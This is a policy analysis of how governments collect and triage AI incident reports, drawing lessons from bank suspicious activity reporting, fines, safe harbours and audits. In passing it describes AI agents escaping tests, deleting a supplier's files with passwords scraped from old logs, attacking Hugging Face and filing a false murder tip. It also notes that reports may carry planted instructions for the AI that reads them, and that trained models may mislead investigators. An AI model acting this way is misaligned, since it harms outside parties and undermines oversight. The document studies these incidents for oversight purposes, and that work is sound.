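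| Recipient | Who reports to it | Can it penalise the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Frontier developers and the public | No, but the attorney general can sue |
| DIGIT (New York, from 2027) | Frontier developers | Yes |
| AI Office (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, through the Commission |
| National authorities (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes |
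| NIST, NSA and CISA (US) | Any company that volunteers | Not under the voluntary guidance |
| White House task force's channel (US) | AI companies, perhaps also critical industries | Undecided |

### Should a regulator receive them?

Companies have a reason to prefer reporting to a body that can't fine them. Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that a voluntary reporting system meant for learning would fail if it sent reports to a regulator whose fines deterred people from filing. They suggest that a government with several goals may need several systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and a separate one for citizens' complaints that can lead to audits. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

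A regulator has advantages too. If a company's lawyers describe the victim of an incident as "a third-party resource", a research agency can only ask for the name, while a regulator can usually demand it. A regulator can also make the company fix the fault. These powers matter more than candour in an emergency or when a company doesn't want to cooperate.

In California, incident reports go to the state's emergency office, which does not enforce SB 53. But the law lets the office pass reports to other state agencies, so a company can't count on its admissions staying there. In New York, DIGIT both receives reports and enforces the law. Developers will therefore write their reports with enforcement in mind, and New York should probably not expect many voluntary near-miss reports through the same channel.

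Independent databases avoid the problem of fines, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the details engineers need and get too little support from industry. Most of the leading contributors to the public AI Incident Database come from civil society. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems other than such databases.

AI companies have also started a private channel. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The forum has piloted this among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says it has led to concrete safety improvements. It thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than compulsory reporting does. Its members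 would have to file the compulsory reports, so they benefit if governments agree. Still, a warning about a new jailbreak is most useful to other developers, and private sharing lets them act on it without waiting for a government office to forward it.

### One incident, several reports

Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent escapes from a test and damages computers in several countries. The developer might have to report to three states and the EU, and the federal government would expect a report as well. If each recipient wants a first report, an update and a final report, the developer has to produce 15 documents. If each of the three stages takes ten hours to write and four hours to adapt for every other recipient, the developer spends 78 hours on reporting, compared with 30 if there were a single form and a single place to send it.

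Duplicate reports also waste the agencies' time, since five analysts read about the same event and may all phone the engineer who is trying to stop it. They make statistics unreliable too. If five agencies each count the event once, a newspaper can easily add up the counts and report five incidents.

In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies.

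A government can reduce the reporting burden by letting companies file once with an office that distributes copies, or by recognising a report made under another law. California's SB 53 already allows the second approach. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer can then comply with SB 53 by following it. But the federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California. If it doesn't, the company saves some work and the state may not learn of the incident.

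A single entry point has weaknesses. The form must meet the shortest deadline and cover the longest list of questions among its recipients, so it could become longer than any of the forms it replaces. If the office misjudges a report, no second reader will catch the mistake. A company that would speak openly to a research agency may also say much less if the same submission goes to a regulator. A workable version would send every recipient the basic facts and let the company add confidential details for particular ones.

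### What capacity costs

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a US law of 2022, companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health care must report serious cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. A company can skip the report if it has already given substantially similar information to another federal agency and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA.

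In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA estimated that the law would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would send some 210,000 reports by 2033. It estimated the cost at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government, or $2.6 billion in total. The government would therefore spend about $5,700 per report. At that rate, the 415 AI reports a year in the earlier estimate for near misses would cost a government about $2.4 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because much of the government's spending would go on systems and staff that the agency needs however many reports arrive.

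Setting up such a system can take longer than funding it. Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to finish the rule. When that deadline passed, three and a half years after the law was enacted, CISA had moved its target to May 2026 and companies still had no duty to report under the law. AI laws that take effect before the receiving office is ready create the opposite problem, because reports arrive before anyone has decided what to do with them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends building the capacity to respond alongside the duty to report, in proportion to the number and severity of incidents an agency expects. This advice is sound, although the Forum's members have an interest in a slow start.

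An agency may need more capacity than its average number of reports suggests. Suppose it receives an average of eight reports a week and has two analysts, who can each handle one a day, or ten a week in total. If reports arrive independently, more than ten will come in nearly one week out of five. Real incidents also cluster, because one discovery prompts other companies to check their logs. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, other developers found similar incidents. An agency therefore needs either spare staff or a good way of deciding which reports can wait.

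### Triage, step by step

Suppose the invented report on Tarn Data, the supplier whose files an AI agent deleted, reaches an agency on a Friday afternoon with eleven others.

An official first checks whether each report is complete. A useful test is whether someone unfamiliar with the incident could act on the report that evening. SB 53's four required items, which Counsel Stack reproduces, are a poor test because the lawyers' evasive version of the Tarn report would arguably pass. If a report doesn't name the victim, the official phones the company. Officials should handle an incomplete report about an agent that is still running before a complete report about one that stopped last month.

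Next, the official should look for duplicates. Tarn may have filed its own report, and another agency may have forwarded the developer's. The official should link these reports and keep all of them, because a second account often adds information. In the study of wildlife collisions with aircraft that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7 percent that other sources had also reported.

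The number of reports about an incident is a poor measure of its importance. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents by October 2025, or 4.4 per incident. The paper also studied 75 incidents with self-driving cars, which had 565 reports, or 7.5 per incident. The difference probably reflects journalists' interest in self-driving cars more than the danger of the incidents.

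The official then scores each report. Severity alone gives a bad order, because some terrible events are over and some moderate ones are getting worse. One simple score multiplies the chance that the account is correct, the harm if it is, and the share of the harm that quick action could still prevent:

| Report | Chance it is correct | Harm (0 to 100) | Share still preventable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
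| Thieves copied a model's weights two months ago | 90% | 100 | 5% | 4.5 |
| An agent may still be inside a hospital's network | 50% | 40 | 80% | 16 |
| An agent deleted Tarn's files, and staff stopped it | 100% | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |

The hospital report comes first, even though the theft is more serious and more certain, because a few hours' delay matters less for the theft. The theft still needs a thorough investigation. The numbers are guesses, and an official with a good reason should be free to overrule them.

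Tarn's report ranks last until the official groups the reports by cause. Two other companies have also reported agents that used passwords from old log files, and all three companies use the same testing tool. Neither of the other reports would have justified much attention alone. Together, the three reports suggest that the tool exposes every company that uses it to the same problem, so the harm is larger than it first appeared and most of it is still preventable. No company could have seen this pattern in its own logs, which is a strong reason for one office to receive reports from all of them.

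Finally, each case needs someone responsible for it. The federal guidance, as Hoefer explains, separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Tarn case is both. An AI specialist should ask why the agent went looking for passwords, and a cybersecurity official should warn the tool's other users the same day. If each assumes the other is phoning those users, no one will warn them. NIST, which brought together more than 400 people in May 2026 to discuss AI incidents, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

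### The value of ranking

In the earlier example of 100,000 flagged events, the agency could read only 400 of the 4,200 reports from groups A and B. It would find about 9 serious events if it picked those 400 at random, and about 61 if the reports arrived ranked.

Both cases have the same volume of reports and the same number of analysts. With the ranking, the agency finds nearly seven times as many serious events because it can see which reports the company thinks look bad. Cutting the volume helps only because it forces the company to reveal that judgement by leaving out group B. A government that keeps the ranking can also take the extra reports, though it has to store them.

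This depends on an honest ranking, and companies have reasons to rank reports too high or too low. If a cautious company puts half of group B in group A, the top group grows to 2,200 reports, and an agency that reads 400 of them finds about 14 serious events. A company that fears exposure may instead rank its worst failures too low. If it moves 30 of the 60 serious events in group A to group B, the agency finds about 33.

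Hiding is also hard to detect by sampling. In a sample of 200 reports from group B, the agency would expect between one and two serious events if the ranking were honest and about three if the company had hidden 30, and a difference that small often arises by chance. The agency would do better to score reports on facts that a company can't easily distort, such as whether an agent left its test environment and how many outside systems it reached, and to ask for an explanation when its score differs sharply from the company's.

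Even an honest company can rank its events badly because it doesn't know what other developers have reported. It would put the Tarn incident near the bottom, for example. Its ranking is good evidence about its own events but almost no evidence about how they compare with other developers' events.

### When many weak reports are useful

Some harms are visible only in large numbers of reports. One complaint that a chatbot gave bad medical advice proves little, but if one group of users complains unusually often, something may be wrong with how the system treats them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, a 2025 paper by Dai and co-authors, describes a method that checks reports as they arrive and looks for groups that are harmed disproportionately often. In tests on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to be at higher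 risk, using only a fraction of the data originally used to find them.

An analyst who checks an ordinary statistical test after every report will eventually get a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's users use voice mode, and the agency suspects that they account for 25 percent of the harm. In a simple sequential test, the agency starts with a score of 1. Each report from a voice user multiplies the score by 25/10, or 2.5, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 75/90, or about 0.83. If voice users face no extra risk, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the agency keeps checking.

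If voice users really account for a quarter of the reports, the score will reach 20 after about 35 reports on average. If they account for only 12 percent, a similar test designed for that smaller difference needs more than 1,400 reports. Having many reports therefore helps here, and nobody has to read each one closely as long as the fields are consistent.

The test compares reports rather than harms, though, so voice users will appear to be at greater risk if they are more willing to complain. Dai and co-authors state the assumptions about reporting behaviour that the conclusion depends on, and an agency would have to check them separately.

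Trends in reports over time are also hard to interpret. A rise in reports can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that people have become more likely to notice and report its failures. Health agencies have the same problem with disease counts, so Abraham and colleagues borrow those agencies' methods and make three corrections.

The first correction accounts for reporting delay. The self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database, so recent months look safer than they were. If an agency has 20 reports for last quarter and estimates from experience that only 40 percent have arrived, its best estimate of the total is 50. The second correction divides incidents by use. If incidents double while the cars drive three times as far, the rate per mile has fallen by a third. The third correction tries to remove the effect of publicity.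 The paper uses Google search trends for this in its study of deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings of real people.

Experts then use the corrected numbers to help them place a type of incident in one of six phases, which run from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare incidents and working controls. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the incident database with better data. They concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate and that experts should make the final decision with the models' help.

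Car use can be measured in miles driven, but the deepfake study had to estimate use from how many people had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. With the task counts suggested earlier for near-miss summaries, an AI agency would not have to guess in this way.

Like rate alerts, these methods suit common harms, because an agency can't wait for 35 hacks like the one on Hugging Face before it acts. A sensible agency would therefore collect short, uniform reports on common problems and count them with software, and have people read the reports on rare and dangerous events.

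### AI as writer and as reader

Software can write up AI incidents as easily as it writes bank reports, so a well-written report will no longer be evidence that a person thought the event mattered. The agency could ask for the underlying log along with the description, and for the name of an employee who has read both.

AI may help the agency more than it helps the filer. In the worst version of the 100,000-event example, the company reported everything and the agency found an average of 0.4 serious events. Suppose a model reads all 100,000 reports, flags 95 of the 100 serious ones and wrongly flags 0.3 percent of the rest. The analysts would then have 395 reports to read, just within their limit of 400, and would find 95 serious events, more than with the company's own ranking. The model could not, however, recover facts that a lawyer had removed from the reports.

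If analysts checked 400 of the rejected reports at random, they would have about a 2 percent chance of finding even one of the five missed events. A better check is to mix in old reports of known serious incidents, with the names and details changed, and see how many the model picks out. Agencies would not be the first to rely on such sorting, since Abraham and colleagues' incidents came with categories that a language model had assigned.

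Incident reports are also unusually risky for an AI model to read. They can include text that an agent wrote or read, which may contain instructions aimed at the next model that processes it. A company could also test many wordings of a report on a similar model and send the one that sounds least alarming. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, have incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to minimise this. An agency should at least avoid using a company's own model to sort reports about that company.

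### Reports from everyone else

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the company knowing, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the businesses that build on models and deploy them. They note that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm adapts its strategy as it spreads. If criminals built a similar worm, a reporting duty that applies only to frontier developers would probably not produce a report about it.

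Matias and Zhang also want New York to make reporting cheaper. This may have little effect on a frontier developer that would lose $20 million from exposure. In the earlier example, such a developer would report only if the chance of discovery were at least about 95 percent, and cutting the cost of a report from $10,000 to $100 lowers that threshold by only a twentieth of a percentage point. A hospital or small business that has found a fault in someone else's model has much less to lose, so a ten-minute form could make the difference between reporting and not reporting.

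Other fields benefit from taking reports from many kinds of people. In an emergency room study that Wei and Heim cite, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and their families also found some. Pesticide reporting in the United States draws on farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres because the harm can appear far from where anyone used the product, and AI harms are at least as scattered.

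The public can also send many reports. If one in 100,000 of a chatbot's billion users filed once a year, the agency would receive 10,000 reports, compared with 415 from companies in the earlier estimate. Most would concern wrong answers or billing. Public reports need a separate queue, with short fixed fields and software to count them, so that they don't delay a developer's warning about an escaped agent.

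Some reports may come from AI agents. Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip through a public form, and California's portal is also open to the public. A filter strict enough to block an AI agent's invented reports could also block a report from a frightened employee using an anonymous address, so someone should regularly review the reports it rejects.

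## Penalties, legal protection and audits

An American bank takes very little legal risk when it files a suspicious activity report (SAR). Federal law protects it from a civil suit by the customer over the report, even if the law did not require the bank to file. A bank has no comparable protection if it examines a strange payment, wrongly decides it is innocent and does not file. Since 2025, US regulators have been trying to make it safer for banks to decide not to file.

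### Making it safer for banks not to file

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued in October with four bank regulators, says banks need not write down why they did not file a SAR. It also says a bank need not file one on a customer who deposits $9,000 in cash twice a week just because the amounts are near $10,000. For the duty to apply, the bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is structuring deposits to avoid the currency report. This could matter a lot, because suspected structuring accounts for a large share of banks' SARs. The law firm Davis Polk quotes Treasury Under Secretary Hurley as calling it "a foolish waste of time" for banks to send such reports on businesses they know are legitimate.

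The other two answers concern a practice that was never required. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time this became an expectation that banks would separately review every customer they had reported, to see whether the activity had continued. A bank that followed the 90-day cycle could file about four SARs a year on the same person. It took FinCEN 25 years to tell banks clearly that both the review and the cycle were optional. Informal advice from an AI agency will probably come to be treated as a requirement too, because no company wants to risk ignoring a suggestion that turns out to be a rule.

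The guidance did not change any legal requirement, so it can reduce filing only if compliance officers believe that examiners will follow it. Financial Services Perspectives (2025), a legal blog, says the guidance's answers clarify expectations that had led to defensive filing.

A rule proposed in April 2026 would go further by limiting when regulators can punish a bank. FinCEN (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary's complaint that supervision has too often involved a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Once a bank has properly set up an anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take major action only over "significant or systemic" failures in running it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* points out that FinCEN concedes in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every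 illicit transaction. The limits would not affect criminal enforcement, and banks would have 12 months to adapt after the final rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

One missed SAR is hardly a systemic failure, so the rule would in effect protect an honest decision not to file. It lowers the chance of a penalty, which has the same effect on the filing decision as lowering the penalty itself. In the earlier example with the highest penalty, halving that chance would stop the company from filing group C, which accounted for 95,800 of its 100,000 reports. The agency would lose the reports of the ten serious events in group C, but it almost never found those events anyway. A nervous bank might still file everything, because nobody has said how many missed reports make a failure systemic.

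Regulators have kept heavy penalties for deliberate misconduct. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The company had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case. It is sensible to impose large fines for wilful neglect and none for reasonable mistakes, because a bank can then avoid a fine by making an effort, without having to report everyone.

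Other changes are less certain. A Senate bill of October 2025, the STREAMLINE Act, is meant to simplify bank reporting. FinCEN's director told legislators in July 2026 that the Treasury's leaders were discussing the thresholds for SARs and currency reports (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*), but the April proposal would not change them. FinCEN's latest proposal, which the FDIC (2026) welcomed on November 17, concerns the checks banks make on their customers.

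Nobody seems to have measured whether the October 2025 guidance changed what banks file, and the published totals can't show it. The government's fiscal year 2025 ended nine days before the guidance appeared, and the record total for calendar year 2025 includes only about twelve weeks after it. Even the total for 2026 will be a poor test, because other categories are growing. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report SAR Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts the rise in reports of cyber events at 30 percent in 2025, and growth like that could easily hide a fall in structuring reports. A better test would compare structuring reports with categories that the guidance did not mention.

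### Fines for AI companies that stay silent

Maximum penalties for not reporting an AI incident vary widely between laws. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the EU's AI Act allows up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table applies these maximums to the earlier example of a company that would lose $20 million from exposure, and assumes a turnover of $50 billion.

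| Law | Maximum fine | The company reports if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million | 95% |
| RAISE Act (New York), later violation | $3 million | 87% |
| AI Act (EU) | $1.5 billion | 1.3% |

The European fine looks far more effective, but a company would expect to pay much less than the maximum, and only if EU law covers the incident. A fine that large can also give a company good reason to report almost everything. If publicity about a trivial event would not harm the company, a $1.5 billion fine makes reporting the event cheaper than not reporting it whenever the chance of a penalty is above 1 in 150,000.

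A government can avoid much of this by basing the fine on what the company left out. The fine should be large for hiding the theft of a model's weights and small or zero for misjudging a borderline event. California's $1 million cap leaves almost no room for that distinction.

A law could also exempt a company from the fine if it wrote down at the time what it knew and why it thought the event fell below the threshold, and if a reasonable person could have agreed. FinCEN is right not to demand such notes from banks, because they review millions of alerts a year. A frontier developer could limit its notes to events that somebody seriously considered reporting, and an auditor could later read all of them.

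This protection matters even more for misuse reports. A legislature that wanted AI companies to report dangerous users might give them the immunity banks have from suits by the people they report. With only that immunity, AI companies would have the same incentive as banks to file in every doubtful case, especially now that British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not making a report. A company also needs protection when it has carefully assessed a user and decided not to call the police.

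### Penalties for empty reports

A fine for failing to report does not stop a company from reporting as little as possible. Bank supervisors sometimes punish a lack of candour. In July 2026 Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million to New York's financial regulator for withholding information about its dealings with Mossack Fonseca, the law firm in the Panama Papers leak. Morrison Foerster notes that the penalty was for how the bank dealt with its regulator rather than for weak money-laundering controls.

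SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a report can contain no false statements and still be useless. The lawyers' version of the hypothetical incident at Tarn Data, the supplier whose files an agent deleted, is an example.

Punishing evasive reports can backfire, though. Suppose the full story has a 60 percent chance of coming out if a company files a vague report, because an official will phone to follow up, but only a 5 percent chance if the company reports nothing. If the fine is the same for a vague report as for no report, the company is much safer reporting nothing. The government would then get no report, when even a vague one would have told it that something had happened.

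The fine for failing to report should therefore be much larger than the fine for evasion, which should apply only when a company leaves a follow-up question unanswered or withholds facts that its own records show it had. Follow-up questions would also discourage a company from sending an agency hundreds of empty reports, because the company would have to answer questions about them.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a think tank's summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, suggests that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, which they would get back in instalments if they took part in good faith. Withholding an instalment would be much easier than winning a court case, although someone would still have to decide what counted as good faith. For compulsory schemes, the paper proposes legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate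 misreporting.

### The report as evidence

Hoefer points out that a report candid enough to help other engineers can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, because it may show what the company knew and when. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack makes this risk more than theoretical, although it followed a public disclosure, not a confidential report.

California keeps companies' incident reports only partly confidential. SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them through a records request. But the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.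 The law's reporting section does not prevent these recipients from using a report against the company that filed it, and the attorney general enforces the law.

The exemption also applies only to what the state must release, so a plaintiff could still ask a court to order the company to produce its own copy. This confidentiality therefore protects companies from bad publicity and lost customers much more than from lawsuits. It leaves them with almost nothing to lose by filing trivial reports, so it may increase the number of reports more than their candour.

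According to Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026), SARs are secret for another reason, which is to stop suspects from learning about a report and then destroying evidence, moving money or fleeing. An AI law could still borrow one distinction from the SAR rules, which keep the report itself secret but let a bank share the underlying transactions and documents.

### What a safe harbour should cover

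To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours, rules that protect a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports. It recommends combining them with independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Kolt's paper also proposes protection from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme.

One objection to legally protecting reports is that a negligent company could save money on monitoring, let an agent damage somebody's systems, and then escape the consequences by reporting it frankly. The usual reply is that the protection covers only the report, so anyone who finds the facts independently can still use them.

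The strength of this reply depends on what "independently" means. Suppose the company reports that its engineer wrongly closed the alarm about Tarn's files. Under a narrow rule, Tarn could not quote the report in court, but it could demand the alarm log and question the engineer. The company would gain little, because Tarn could prove the same thing from the log. Under a broad rule, Tarn could not use any evidence that the report had led it to. That would give the company a strong reason to be candid, but the more it confessed, the less evidence Tarn could use, which could leave Tarn with no way to prove negligence.

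Governments should probably be more willing to waive their own fines than victims' claims. A state can reasonably give up some penalties in exchange for information, but it has no good reason to take compensation away from victims like Tarn. A safe harbour will therefore do less to encourage reporting of incidents with victims than of near misses, where there is nobody to compensate and the company mainly fears the regulator.

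Aviation makes a similar distinction. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days does not pay a fine, even if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the violation another way. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name and keeps no copy, so the pilot has proof of reporting and NASA cannot reveal who reported. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* compares ASRS with SAFE, an AI alliance that collects reports from companies, and the table adds California to the comparison.

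| | ASRS | SAFE | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA, not the FAA | The alliance itself | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Only the reporter, once NASA has returned the slip | The alliance, which plans to remove names | The state, though its public summaries are anonymous |
| Protection from fines | Yes, for inadvertent violations | None | None in the reporting section |

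The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a good model for reporting near misses, but it would need changes to work for AI. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are so few frontier developers that almost any detailed report would identify the company. For example, a report of about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face would have identified the developer even with its name removed. Companies therefore need protection from fines more than they need anonymity.

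The ten-day limit would also have to start on the day the company noticed the event. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false murder tip, so a limit that started on the day of the event would have excluded the company. Excluding repeat offenders is harder. A pilot can avoid breaking the same rule twice, but a developer that runs millions of tasks will have many near misses, so a rule that protected only the first would soon leave every developer unprotected. A better rule would exclude a company that reported a near miss and then failed to fix the cause.

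India's AI governance guidelines separate reporting from punishment in another way. They set out plans for a national incident database that would be used to learn from AI incidents, not to penalise those who report them. This choice is easier for India than for California because India has no frontier developers and so gives up fewer fines. Many governments have little to give up, since only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped in twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. An appeal to good will may persuade a hospital to report a fault in somebody else's model, but it is much less likely to persuade a developer to report its own worst failure.

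### A lower fine for coming forward

Kaplow and Shavell showed that reducing fines for companies that report themselves need not weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a company that hides an incident has a 5 percent chance of paying a $1 million fine, an average cost of $50,000. If a company that reports itself pays slightly less than $50,000, reporting is cheaper. A careless company still expects each incident to cost it about $50,000, so it has nearly as much reason to prevent incidents as before.

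This argument supports reducing the fine rather than waiving it entirely. If reporting wiped out the whole penalty, the state's fines would give companies a reason to report incidents but not to prevent them. A full waiver may still be acceptable when victims can sue or when customers punish the company, and it may be the only way to learn about a near miss.

The argument also assumes that the fine is most of what the company stands to lose. If exposure would cost $20 million, hiding the incident costs about $1.05 million on average, and reporting it costs $20 million even with no fine. The state would have to pay the company about $19 million to make reporting no more expensive than hiding, which would be absurd and unpopular.

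Finally, a discount for reporting can only encourage a company to report incidents it knows about, and a developer may not learn for months what its agents did. If a company could claim the discount at any time, it might even put off looking for incidents. The discount should therefore depend on the company having searched its logs at regular intervals.

### Audits of what companies did not report

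Each of these measures works better when companies expect outsiders to find what they leave out of their reports, but SB 53 provides no systematic way to look for omissions. The table shows how large a fine would have to be for reporting to cost a company less than staying silent, ignoring the small cost of writing the report.

| Chance of discovery | Loss from exposure | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
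| 5% | $20 million | More than $380 million |
| 5% | $2 million | More than $38 million |
| 50% | $20 million | More than $20 million |
| 50% | $2 million | More than $2 million |

Raising the chance of discovery from 5 to 50 percent cuts the necessary fine by 95 percent. Cutting the loss from exposure by 90 percent, for example through confidentiality and a safe harbour, reduces the fine by 90 percent too. With both changes, a fine close to New York's current maximum would be enough. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a government that finds huge fines politically impossible should focus on audits and legal protection.

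Random checks across all events would rarely find a hidden incident. An auditor would do much better to check the events most likely to include one: alarms that staff closed as false, runs in which an agent contacted an outside system, and cases where staff discussed reporting and decided against it. If there are 1,000 such events and the company has hidden four serious incidents among them, a random sample of 400 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one.

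The auditor must choose the sample from the original logs, because a company that hides an incident will also leave it off any list it prepares. For misuse reports, the auditor could work under strict privacy rules to sample the accounts that staff reviewed but did not refer to the police.

Audits can also cause over-reporting. If auditors criticise companies only for omissions, as bank examiners have tended to do, companies will file more reports to avoid criticism. Auditors should therefore also read a sample of the filed reports and tell the company which ones were useless. Kolt's paper suggests independent auditors approved by the regulator. Auditors have an obvious reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them.

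Another way to test a company is to plant incidents. With the consent of a few senior managers, an auditor could stage 20 harmless control failures and count how many reports reached the agency's test inbox. If 14 did, the best estimate would be that the company catches and reports 70 percent of such events, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. The test would reveal weak monitors and alarms that staff ignore. It would be a poor test of honesty, because once the managers who know about it get involved, they know that reporting a fake incident won't harm the company.

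To judge whether a company reports honestly, an agency has to compare the company's reports with real incidents that others disclosed. If victims, researchers and whistleblowers reveal ten incidents at a company and the agency already had reports on six, the company had reported 60 percent of them. It probably reported a smaller share of the incidents that nobody else revealed, since a company has the most reason to report what it expects others to discover.

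## Feedback to companies and correction of the rules

Suppose a bank's compliance officer sends the government 200 suspicious activity reports (SARs) a year, 100 about customers who split up cash deposits and 100 about sudden transfers abroad. Investigators find 1 of the deposit reports and 30 of the transfer reports useful. If the investigators shared this, the officer could spend less time on deposits and look harder at transfers. Without that feedback, the officer will probably keep treating both alike, and the only correction will come from an examiner who thinks a report is missing.

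British experience suggests that reports get worse when the companies filing them receive little feedback. The UK's financial intelligence unit was receiving so many suspicious activity reports (SARs) that it moved staff from outreach to processing, and its officials told the US Government Accountability Office that the quality of the reports then fell. A 2018 evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, also found that the lack of feedback seemed to have badly damaged the value of British SARs. Neither judgement rests on a controlled comparison, but the problem could plausibly perpetuate itself, because officials who are busy processing poor reports have little time to explain how to write better ones.

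Feedback alone will not stop defensive filing, though. In the earlier example, where a report costs $200 and the penalty for a missing one is $1 million, a bank files whenever the chance of a penalty is above 1 in 5,000. If the agency tells the bank that only 1 in 1,000 reports of a certain kind matters, filing them may still be cheaper. So the agency also has to promise in writing that it will not punish the bank for not filing them.

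### What American banks hear back

In 2019 GAO reported that financial institutions wanted more feedback on their own SARs, which they found laborious to write. FinCEN had started giving such feedback in 2017, but irregularly and to relatively few institutions. Some agencies had figures on how useful the reports were, but FinCEN shared these only occasionally, for example in speeches.

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which requires FinCEN to give each institution, as far as practicable, a summary of which of its SARs proved useful. The Justice Department must now produce yearly statistics on how often bank reports lead to a subpoena, warrant or other legal step, how much time passes before anyone uses them, and how much they contribute to arrests and convictions.

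GAO found in 2022 that the Justice Department's first yearly report contained none of these statistics. The department said it had asked 18 agencies for information, and the report included descriptions by 12 of them of how they used bank reports. FinCEN already had the few numbers in the report, including a finding from an earlier GAO survey. The report left out two agencies that had relevant data. The tax agency's criminal investigators knew that 13 percent of their investigations had begun with a bank report, and the Secret Service had counted 313 investigations that used bank reports in 2020 and 275 in 2021. The tax agency had not answered the department's email because the employee responsible had left. Secret Service officials did not know of any request, and the department had no procedure for following up.

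Justice Department officials said that tracing the use of reports would be prohibitively expensive with their current systems. Money Laundering Watch, a blog from the law firm Ballard Spahr, concludes that the department "simply declined to do it". That is a little harsh, because tracing is difficult. Investigators may read more than 100 bank reports for one case, and some of these only lead them to other reports. Their case files do not record which report led to which piece of evidence. Prosecutors rarely cite suspicious activity reports (SARs) in court, and grand jury secrecy limits what agencies may record. The law also does not define "use", so one agency might count a search and another only a new investigation.

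Suppose investigators read 100 reports, 8 of them help, and a court convicts one person. The agency could truthfully report a usefulness rate of 100, 8 or 1 percent, depending on whether it counts all the reports used in the successful case, only those that helped, or convictions.

GAO accepted that tracing was hard but pointed out that the secrecy rules protect individual reports, not totals. Much of the work also comes from tracing reports at the end of a case, when somebody has to search thousands of documents. An investigator who has just read a report knows whether it contained anything new and could record that in a few seconds.

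### What has improved since 2022

The totals have improved. According to GAO, the Justice Department began involving its statisticians in January 2023, and its second yearly report had more statistics. The department also surveyed its agencies about what they would need to record the rest. FinCEN publishes yearly figures too, and its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2023* presents them as part of its commitment under the same law. By FinCEN's count, the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank reports in fiscal 2025, and courts convicted 2,795, though this link does not show that a report helped. FinCEN's review still does not give the time between filing and use.

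IRS (2025) credits bank reports with helping the tax agency identify $21.1 billion in fraud over three years. A total like this can reassure a bank that the system matters, but a compliance officer can't use it to work out what to change.

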